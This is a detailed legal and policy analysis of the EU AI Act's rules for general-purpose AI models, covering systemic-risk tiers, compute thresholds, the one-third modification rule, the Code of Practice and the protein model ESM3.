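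Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) reject this reading in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They argue that capability is necessary but not sufficient, and that a model must also meet the separate definition of systemic risk. Otherwise, they say, a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would be in the upper tier even though it posed no such risk.

The rebuttal procedure supports the reading that high-impact capabilities alone do not put a model in the upper tier. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risks "although it meets that requirement", meaning the requirement of high-impact capabilities. If capability were enough, a provider that had conceded it would have nothing left to argue. But the procedure also puts the burden of proof on the provider. Probably the best way to reconcile the articles is to place a highly capable model in the upper tier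 unless its provider proves that it poses no systemic risk. For most providers, the result will be much the same as if capability were enough.

The difference matters more when the Commission designates a model for its reach. For example, thousands of companies might use a mediocre model in hiring tools. Article 51 allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and Annex XIII counts business users. But if the definition of systemic risk also applies, the Commission would have to find a risk specific to capabilities that this model may not have. Applying the definition that strictly would leave little use for designation by reach, which is a good argument against doing so.

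Much depends on the word "specific". Hacker and his co-authors consider three meanings:

- The *type* of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude almost everything, since older models can also help with disinformation or cyberattacks.
- The *level* of risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with biological weapons would count if a new model gave attackers much more of it than an old one.
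- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have but share with others, such as writing text. Large-scale discrimination could then count too.

They would prefer the last but conclude that the second fits the Act best, because Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. This seems right, but it oddly implies that if old and new models were equally biased against women, the bias would not be a systemic risk, however many applicants it affected. Hacker and colleagues cite older image models that people used to make fake nude pictures, a harm that the AI Omnibus has since addressed with a ban.

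They also warn of a "moving target". As better models appear, an older one may no longer count as among the most advanced, even though it is as dangerous as before and people use it in the same way. The fixed compute threshold limits this problem, since a model above 10^25 FLOP stays above it. But a provider could still argue in a rebuttal that its model is no longer among the most advanced, especially if a long time passed between planning and release.

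The definition also requires an impact on the EU "market", which raises a similar difficulty. Read narrowly, "market" would cover only economic effects, and discrimination or damage to elections would fit poorly. Hacker and his co-authors favour a broad reading because the definition itself mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole. They also propose changing the law to define systemic risk by the harm and state separately which models have the extra duties, which would remove most of these problems. Legislators could keep a compute threshold as a practical way to limit the number of regulated companies, without implying that smaller models pose no systemic risk. Until legislators make this change or the Court of Justice rules on the wording, providers have good grounds for a dispute.

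### Two precedents in EU digital law

The AI Act's upper tier resembles two earlier EU laws that impose extra duties on the largest digital companies, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Bommasani and Kutterer had both used the DSA's tiers for online platforms as a comparison. The DMA aims to promote competition by regulating "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers.

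| | AI Act, upper tier | DSA, very large platforms | DMA, gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute | 45 million monthly users in the EU | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus high turnover or market value |
| Effect of crossing it | Presumption of high-impact capabilities | Designation | Presumption of gatekeeper status |
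| What the company can dispute | Whether the model poses systemic risks | The user count | Whether the service is really a gateway |
| Designation below the threshold | Yes, under Annex XIII | No | Yes, after a market investigation |

The DSA lists four groups of systemic risks that platforms must assess, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, but it does not define systemic risk. Hacker and his co-authors think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it does not restrict the concept to the most advanced services. Their case is good for bias and disinformation, since these harms grow with the size of the audience, but user numbers are a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

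The DSA also gives the Commission better information about reach, because platforms have to publish their user numbers every six months. Annex XI of the AI Act requires providers to document compute but not user numbers, so the Commission would have to request or estimate the figures it needs to designate a widely used model.

The AI Act and the DSA can both apply to the same product, such as a chatbot inside a social network. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a platform that manages its risks under the DSA is presumed to meet the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The presumption fails if the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover. Help with weapons or cyberattacks would probably be such a risk.

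The rebuttal procedure closely follows the DMA's, including the phrase "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and the word "exceptionally". Annex XIII also reuses the DMA's figure of 10,000 business users. Some rebuttals under the DMA have succeeded. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways, although all three had crossed the thresholds.

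AI providers should be cautious about taking encouragement from this. Under the DMA, a company can point to the circumstances in which its service operates, such as how customers use it, whereas the AI Act refers to the "specific characteristics" of the model. A provider that planned to sell a powerful model only to a few hospitals might be told that this was a fact about its customers, not its model. It could reply that Recital 110 includes distribution among the factors that influence risk.

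The DMA also sets a clearer standard for the argument. It defines a gatekeeper by three qualities, including an "entrenched and durable position", and uses the numbers only as evidence of them. A company can therefore accept the numbers and still dispute the qualities. Under the AI Act, a provider has to make the same kind of argument, but the Act defines systemic risk in terms of the capabilities that the provider has already conceded. The DMA gives the Commission 45 working days to decide on designation once it has complete information, and allows it to open a market investigation if the arguments raise serious doubts. Article 52 has no equivalent deadline or investigation, so a provider like the Lisbon company could finish training its model before it knew which tier the model was in.

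## Dividing duties between model makers, modifiers and product builders

The 2024 text sets out the duties of a model's provider but gives little guidance on models that pass from one company to another. Article 25 covers companies that rebrand, repurpose or substantially modify a high-risk *system*, but the Act has no matching article for models. Under its preamble, fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one (Recital 97), and a modifier's duties should cover only the modification (Recital 109). The Act does not specify how much change makes a new model. Most companies adapt somebody else's model instead of training their own, so many could become model providers if a small change were enough.

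### From the model maker to the employer

Suppose a developer sells a language model to a firm in Vienna, which trains it further on German employment documents. A recruitment company builds its CV tool on the Vienna firm's version, and an employer uses the tool to fill a vacancy. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) calls these four roles foundation model provider, fine-tuner, integrator and deployer.

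| Company | What it owes | What it needs from the company before it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The duties of its model's tier | Nothing |
| Vienna firm | Nothing as a model provider, unless it changes the model a great deal | The original model's size, training compute and known faults |
| Recruitment company | The high-risk requirements for its tool | Information on the model's abilities, limits and training data |
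| Employer | Human oversight, monitoring, and keeping the tool's logs for at least six months | Instructions for use |

The Act gives a right to information to companies that build a model into a system. The Vienna firm only retrains a model and sells it on, so it is not clearly one of them. The recruitment company can ask for the developer's documentation, but if the Vienna firm is not a model provider, nobody has to document the fine-tuning, which may be where a bias came from.

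Article 25(4) helps a little by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and help they will give. But the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation. CERRE adds that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain. Until then, the recruitment company mostly has to rely on its contracts.

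### Which models count as general-purpose

The European Commission dealt with model makers and modifiers earlier, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties on models began to apply. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

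A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The compute figure is based on Recital 98, which treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that eight unnamed models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can qualify with less than 10^23.

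Three months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure because it decided that several of its earlier examples, which were research models from universities and non-profits, were unrepresentative. The lower tier is still large. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of at least 201 models above the new figure and another 126 that might be. In April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reported that only 11 companies had models above 10^25 FLOP.

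The guidelines also define a model's lifecycle, which starts with the large pre-training run and includes everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The developer must therefore keep its documentation current and, for models in the upper tier, keep reassessing the risks. The consultation version would have treated some large updates by the developer as new models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the compute test for new models now applies only to other companies that modify a model.

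This spares developers from arguing over which update makes a new model, but it can also delay compliance. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that grace period to their whole lifecycle. A developer that keeps improving an old model can therefore keep the later deadline, even if the improved version is far more capable.

Under the guidelines, the Commission will consider the Lisbon company's claim that its model will be weaker than the leading ones. But the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to leave the upper tier, so removing material on pathogens and hacking may not help the company stay out of it.

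### The one-third rule

A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

Suppose the developer in the example trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

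6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. The Vienna firm fine-tunes all the parameters on a billion tokens, roughly the length of 10,000 books:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP

The firm has used a five-thousandth of the compute that would make it a provider. Since the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the comparison depends only on the amount of data. To become a provider, the firm would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the developer used. Very few companies modify models on this scale, so the European Commission expects in its *General FAQ* that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

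If the firm crossed the threshold by modifying a lower-tier model, it would have to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary would cover only the data it had added. If the model were in the upper tier, the firm would take on all the upper-tier duties for the modified model and would have to notify the Commission.

The firm may not know how much compute the developer used. The Act makes developers record the figure for the authorities, but does not list it among the facts they must give to companies downstream. If the firm cannot estimate it either, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead: about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a lower-tier model and 3.3 × 10^24 for an upper-tier one. (The summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives these fallback figures as though they were the ordinary rule.)

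The fallback is much stricter for most models. If the Vienna firm trained on a trillion tokens, it would use 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is above the fallback threshold, which applies when the firm doesn't know the developer's training compute, but well below the threshold that applies when it does. A developer that withholds this figure can therefore leave its customers with duties they would not otherwise have. The Commission could fix this by adding training compute to the information that developers must pass on.

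The consultation had used fixed figures for everyone:

| | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^23 FLOP |
| Modifier of a lower-tier model becomes a provider | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original compute |
| Modifier of an upper-tier model becomes a provider | Above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Above a third of the original compute |
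| Original and added compute together pass 10^25 FLOP | Modifier enters the upper tier | No separate rule |

The Commission defends the relative threshold on grounds of equal treatment. Training on a given amount of new data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, so a fixed threshold would catch modifiers of large models too easily. That is a good reason to adjust for the number of parameters, but the one-third rule also adjusts for the amount of data in the original training, which this argument does not support.

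The results are odd for the largest models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without taking on any of a model provider's duties. A new model trained with that same amount of compute would be in the upper tier.

Dropping the rule on combined compute left another gap. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes the 10^25 threshold, but the company has added less than a third of the original compute. The original developer is not responsible for another company's changes, so the model can end up with no provider who owes the upper-tier duties. The Commission could still apply its general test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

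### The Code of Practice

The guidelines set out who has duties, and the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, describes how to meet them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code, with input from more than a thousand organisations and individuals. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The transparency chapter is built around a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter describes what a copyright policy should contain. The safety and security chapter is for providers in the upper tier, although those in the lower tier may follow it too.

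Under that last chapter, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will find, assess and reduce systemic risks. It must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company sets in advance the level of each risk it will accept, and it may go ahead with a model only if the risks stay within those limits. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model with the evidence for its decision. It must also report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

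Neither Article 55 nor the Code defines an acceptable level of risk, but the Code partly fills this gap by requiring each signatory to commit to a level and defend it. The Code also restores some of the outside testing that negotiators dropped in December 2023. Signatories generally need independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The Commission has acknowledged that the market for such evaluators is still immature.

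The chapter also covers company management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines its eighth commitment, which requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking independently that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The provider must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which will be much harder for the AI Office to verify than how responsibilities are assigned.

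Kroet (2025) reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose leaders had argued in 2023 against regulating foundation models, also signed. By September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including Anthropic and Cohere. At least one small company, Accexible, was on the list in April but was no longer on it by September.

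xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not listed as signatories either. These absences matter to downstream companies because Meta and the three Chinese developers have all released widely used open models.

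Kaplan has a point about some details. Article 55 does not mention risk culture or independent evaluators. A voluntary code may ask for more than the law does, but this one also affects companies that don't sign it. They have to report to the AI Office how they comply with the Act, and the Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Meta can reject the Code, but it will probably still have to explain its compliance by comparing its measures with the Code's.

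Signatories get less in return than the Spanish presidency offered in November 2023, when following an approved code would have created a presumption of compliance. Now only harmonised technical standards, which do not exist yet, will have that effect. The Commission promises signatories that it will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and it may reduce their fines. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the pressure had limits. The Commission has so far not used its power to make the Code generally valid through an implementing act.

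### Cases that fit the rules badly

Compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects safety. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 10 million tokens of text in which a model answers dangerous questions instead of refusing them would take about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is about 1/500,000 of the compute that would make the modifier a provider. In the consultation, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. This assumption is hard to accept for open models if safeguards are part of what makes a model safe enough to release.

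The best reading of the current rules is probably that the original developer remains responsible for the effects of small modifications. The Commission says a developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will affect systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of small ones. An upper-tier developer would then have to test before release how dangerous its model becomes when someone removes the safeguards, but no one has to do this for lower-tier models. Duties on the modifier would add little in the worst cases, because someone who wants a model for building weapons will not submit the required documentation.

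It can also be unclear who modified the model. If the Vienna firm uploads its documents and the developer trains the model on them using its own servers, the firm never holds the weights. The guidelines mention control over the weights as an important factor, so the developer could count as the modifier, and the change would then be part of the original model's lifecycle. The developer would be responsible for a version trained on data it may never have looked at.

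When a product combines several models, each model keeps its own provider and tier, however capable the combination is. A recruitment tool might use one model to read CVs and another to write the summaries, and the recruitment company would have to work out which model caused a fault. But if someone merges the weights of two models into one, the Commission adds up their training compute, so two models at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would become one upper-tier model at 1.2 × 10^25. Merging takes almost no compute, and the Commission's guidelines do not specify whether the second model's training counts as part of the modification. If it does, a hobbyist could become the provider of an upper-tier model within hours. Otherwise, the merged model may have no provider.

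An agent, a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with other software, can be much more capable than the model alone. Its builder adds tools, memory and instructions without training anything, so the one-third rule never applies. The builder counts as the provider of a system, with duties that depend on the system's purpose. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, notes that the 2026 draft covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision among several agents. An agent that is good at breaking into computers has no stated high-risk purpose, so the Act relies on the model's developer to address that danger, though the developer may not know what tools others will connect.

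A company that puts its own model into its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both sets of duties, even if it never sells the model separately. It also has both if it uses the model only internally, provided the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The information problem disappears because the people who know the training data and those who design the product work for the same company, but no outside customer can complain about poor documentation. There was a separate dispute over which authority supervises such a company.

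Duties can also depend on where a developer allows its model to be used. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model in the EU and the recruitment company builds on it there anyway, the recruitment company becomes the model's provider. It would then have to document training it took no part in. This resembles the loophole in the Council's 2022 text, which let a developer avoid duties by banning high-risk uses in its terms. This rule is easier to defend because the developer has stayed out of the EU market, but a small company could take on these duties unknowingly if it missed a clause in the licence.

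### Four principles for allocating duties

Teichmann argues that the Act's division of duties reflects four principles: control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. These principles often place responsibility on the same company, but they can conflict, as in the case of a biased hiring tool.

Under the principle of control, a duty falls on whoever can change the thing that causes harm. If bias comes from the original training data, the duty falls on the developer. This principle explains why employers are responsible for human oversight and developers for training. It works less well for open models. Teichmann argues that their developers have lighter duties because they have lost control of the model, but they chose to give up that control, and rewarding the choice with lighter duties would encourage careless releases. The Act avoids this problem in the upper tier, where open models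 get no exemption.

The foreseeability principle places the duty on whoever could have expected the harm. The developer can foresee that a language model will pick up stereotypes, and a recruitment company using the model can foresee which applicants those stereotypes will hurt. Both should act, so the principle does not divide the work between them. It also has no natural limit, because one can foresee almost any use of a general-purpose model. Hacker made this complaint about Parliament's text in 2023.

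The capability criterion assigns duties to whoever has the money and expertise to deal with a risk. That is usually the developer, but a bank that builds on a start-up's model has far more lawyers and engineers than the start-up, though it lacks access to the training data. A benefit criterion would make the company that profits from a use responsible for its risks, which seems fair for the recruitment company and would spare non-profit developers. But profiting from a model does not give a company the ability to fix it, and a free model can do as much damage as an expensive one.

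Control is the best starting point for assigning most duties, since a company cannot fix something it has no power to change. Companies should also have to pass information to those who lack control, and developers should have to look for serious misuse, because nobody further down the chain will. Schnurr, in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, similarly wants responsibility to fall on the actors best placed to manage the risk, and suggests that the AI Office publish voluntary model contract terms for sharing information.

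### What companies told interviewers

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) sought the views of people affected by the AI Act in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In September and October 2025, they held 15 semi-structured interviews, most of them by video and under an hour long, and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose people from companies of different sizes and from civil society organisations, recorded and transcribed the interviews, and grouped the answers into themes.

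The sample is small, and many of the named companies are German. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviews are therefore a good source on the kinds of problems companies run into, but not on how common each problem is.

Most of the companies supported the Act's aims and its risk-based approach, but responsibility along the chain was one of their main complaints. The forklift maker Jungheinrich called it a "chicken-and-egg problem" because the provider does not know what the deployer will use the system for, and so cannot supply everything the deployer needs. A small legal technology company said that with open models it had "no real insight into how they were trained". Tiplu, which makes medical software, had seen tenders in which customers asked suppliers to promise compliance with all present and future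 legal requirements that might apply. Customers who do not understand the rules are apparently using contracts to push the whole risk onto their suppliers.

BMW objected that once a company's fine-tuning crosses the threshold, the company faces some duties that only the original developer can fulfil, such as those on copyright and cybersecurity. The guidelines largely resolve this for lower-tier models, since the modifier's copyright duties cover only the data it added. The objection still holds for upper-tier models, because a modifier has to assess the risks of the whole modified model and may know little about how the original developer trained and protected it. BMW still considered the matter unresolved months after the guidelines appeared, which suggests that non-binding guidance has not reassured even large companies.

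Hacker and colleagues propose a binding rule for models, similar to Article 25. A company would become a provider if it put its own name on a model or used at least a third of the original compute to modify it. Below that figure, it would do "consequence scanning", which means checking whether the change had made the model materially riskier, for example through biased data. This seems a sensible addition, because it would cost the Vienna firm little and produce the record that the recruitment company now lacks. The rule on names is harsher, because a small company that resells an unchanged model under its own brand would have to document somebody else's training.

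The study also calls for developers to have an enforceable duty to cooperate with companies that build high-risk systems. Parliament's 2023 text included one, but it disappeared when the legislators moved the rules on models into their own chapter. The study argues that under Article 25(4), authorities can punish a supplier for having no agreement, but not for giving poor help under one. It somewhat overstates the gap for closed models, because their developers already owe downstream companies information under Article 53, and companies that don't get it can complain to the AI Office. The gap does exist for open models in the lower tier, and the study proposes narrowing it by limiting the open-source exemption from documentation to small and medium-sized developers.

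Their last proposal is that developers voluntarily deposit a reference copy of each model, so that a company accused of causing harm could test whether the original behaved the same way. If a developer had deposited nothing, courts would presume that its model was at fault until the developer showed otherwise. The recruitment company could run the same CVs through both versions to see whether the bias came from the original model or from its own changes. It can already do this with an open model if it has kept a copy, so deposits would mainly help customers of closed models, whose developers can change or withdraw a version before anyone has examined it.

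## Whether the compute threshold still picks out the right models

The heaviest duties in the Act depend on a model's tier, which depends mostly on whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. When negotiators settled on that threshold in December 2023, The Future Society counted two models above it. Developers have since trained dozens more above it, and some have built strong models with far less compute.

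### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for a compute threshold. Training compute is easy to calculate in advance, and outsiders can check it. For example, the company that rents out the processors can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model or its data. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below it will usually get a weaker model. And since compute costs money, the threshold spares small firms without having to define "small".

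One proposal would use the compute threshold only to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. Some precautions could start at the threshold, as long as regulators can lift them later if they prove unnecessary. More precise measures, such as capability tests, would determine a developer's final obligations.

Heim and Koessler find the EU Act mostly consistent with this. That seems right for the duty to mitigate, since its content depends on the risks that the provider finds. It is less true of the rules for leaving the upper tier, which is much harder to leave than to enter. A provider whose tests show little danger still has all the upper-tier duties unless its rebuttal succeeds, and the Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for a rebuttal.

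A later study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, recommends a narrower use of compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still find no better measure available before release, but they advise against using compute to track a particular level of capability over time. They suggest using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing the threshold regularly. Heim co-authored both studies, so their agreement on the basic case for compute is not independent support. The change of emphasis is more significant, because a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to be updated as those models change.

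### From two models to more than thirty

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. The list ends with models from mid-2025, so today's number is almost certainly higher. Bertuzzi (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, April 2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

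The 33 models come from only 12 developers, and a company with five models needs only one safety framework and one compliance team. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter had assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have upper-tier duties. Twelve is within that range, although the list includes the Saudi oil company Aramco and others that may never offer their models in the EU. It also includes Mistral, as Jack Clark guessed in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

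Many of these figures are rough. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 as high-precision estimates. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on the scores would have put that model in the wrong tier, so the AI Office needs the providers' own figures.

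Forecasts point to steep growth in the number of models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many models would soon exceed even a threshold ten times higher. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range from 10, if investment stalls, to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. These counts leave out less notable models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model.

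If fifty models are dangerous, all fifty belong in the tier, so a long list is not a failure in itself. But the Act defines the tier by the capabilities of the *most advanced* models, and a fixed threshold falls steadily further below the compute used to train them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 46 times the threshold.

### Strong models below the line

The threshold can also miss models. The formula of six operations per parameter per token makes this easy to check where developers publish the size of a model and the amount of training data, as they did for these four:

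| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen-2.5 72B (Alibaba, 2024) | 73 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

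The amounts of data are similar, so the differences come mainly from the second column. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters in total, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B. But it is a "mixture of experts", which uses only a small part of the model to process each token, and the formula counts only that part. Training it therefore took about a thirteenth as much compute as the Llama model. To reach 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 52 trillion tokens.

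DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest problem for the threshold. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, judges its performance comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3, though it inferred GPT-4o's figure from benchmark scores. If GPT-4o's abilities justify placing it in the upper tier, the case for placing DeepSeek-V3 there is about as strong.

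In the threshold's defence, GPT-4o was already seven months old by then, and OpenAI had moved on to stronger models. The threshold may still identify the leading models while missing those that catch up using less compute. The Act's other routes into the upper tier could still reach such models, but they require someone to judge a model's capabilities, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary at the first stage.

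The consequences are largest for open models because the open-source exemption does not apply to the upper tier. All four developers in the table let people download their models' weights.

### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

The most general reason is that algorithms are improving. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that they become about three times as efficient each year, so after three years developers would need only 1/27 of the compute for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. At that rate of improvement, a developer could have matched it by March 2026 with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. The rate is only an average, but even a much lower one would put the model below the threshold.

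Distillation can be quicker still. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens of text and trains a smaller model on them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Act counts this compute towards the smaller model's total, but it is only about 2% of what Meta used to train the original. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably also fell below 10^25 FLOP.

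In reinforcement learning after the main training run, the model attempts many problems, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to leave all training after the main run out of the compute count, because it used little compute, was hard to measure, and fell outside the research linking compute to performance. They acknowledged that improvements made after the main run could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Erben and co-authors, including Heim, recommend that the EU instead count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

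The last problem is that the training total leaves out compute spent when people use the model, so counting more kinds of training cannot solve it. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and more computation at that stage can produce a better answer. Epoch AI does not infer the training compute of such models from their benchmark scores, because the old relationship between the two may not hold. It still thinks o1 and o3 were above the threshold, since OpenAI probably built them on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. This again suggests that the threshold picks out the most capable models more reliably than those just below them.

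These trends support different changes to the threshold. Like Bas in 2023, Heim and Koessler see reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it. They add that the right level depends partly on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

If 10^25 FLOP marked a dangerous level of capability in December 2023, and algorithms have improved threefold each year, the equivalent threshold today is about 4 × 10^23. If it marked the frontier, and the largest training runs have kept growing fourfold each year, the rate Heim and Koessler report up to 2024, the equivalent is about 6 × 10^26, some 1,700 times the first figure.

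The Act's relative standard supports a higher compute threshold. But older models stay as dangerous as they were, so raising the threshold makes sense only if the authorities have another way to deal with the models that drop below it.

### The protein model ESM3

ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's model for designing proteins, is a test case for those other ways. A user enters what is known about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research. EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters, only through an online service with safety filters.

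In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the Commission should place ESM3 in the upper tier. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. The provider should therefore have to assess and reduce this danger, for example by restricting access.

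They concede that the Act does not meaningfully cover ESM3 today, because only general-purpose models can enter the upper tier. ESM3 does not meet the language criterion in the Commission's guidelines, which also give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. But the guidelines are not binding, and the Act never defines "significant generality". Recital 98 mentions a billion parameters, which even the small version of ESM3 exceeds. ESM3 also performs several distinct tasks, including predicting structures and designing new proteins.

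If the Commission accepted that a model can be general *within* biology, it could designate ESM3 under Article 51(1)(b), which does not require 10^25 FLOP. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, and that Recital 110 mentions lower barriers to weapons development. The legislators evidently had biological risks in mind.

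The best objection to this reading is that it stretches "general-purpose" too far, since all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. If that is general enough, other specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, may also qualify, and their developers would take on duties written for much more versatile models. The reference to biological sequences does not require this reading, because it can apply to a language model that handles DNA or proteins as well as text. The Act also defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which are hard to compare with those of a protein model.

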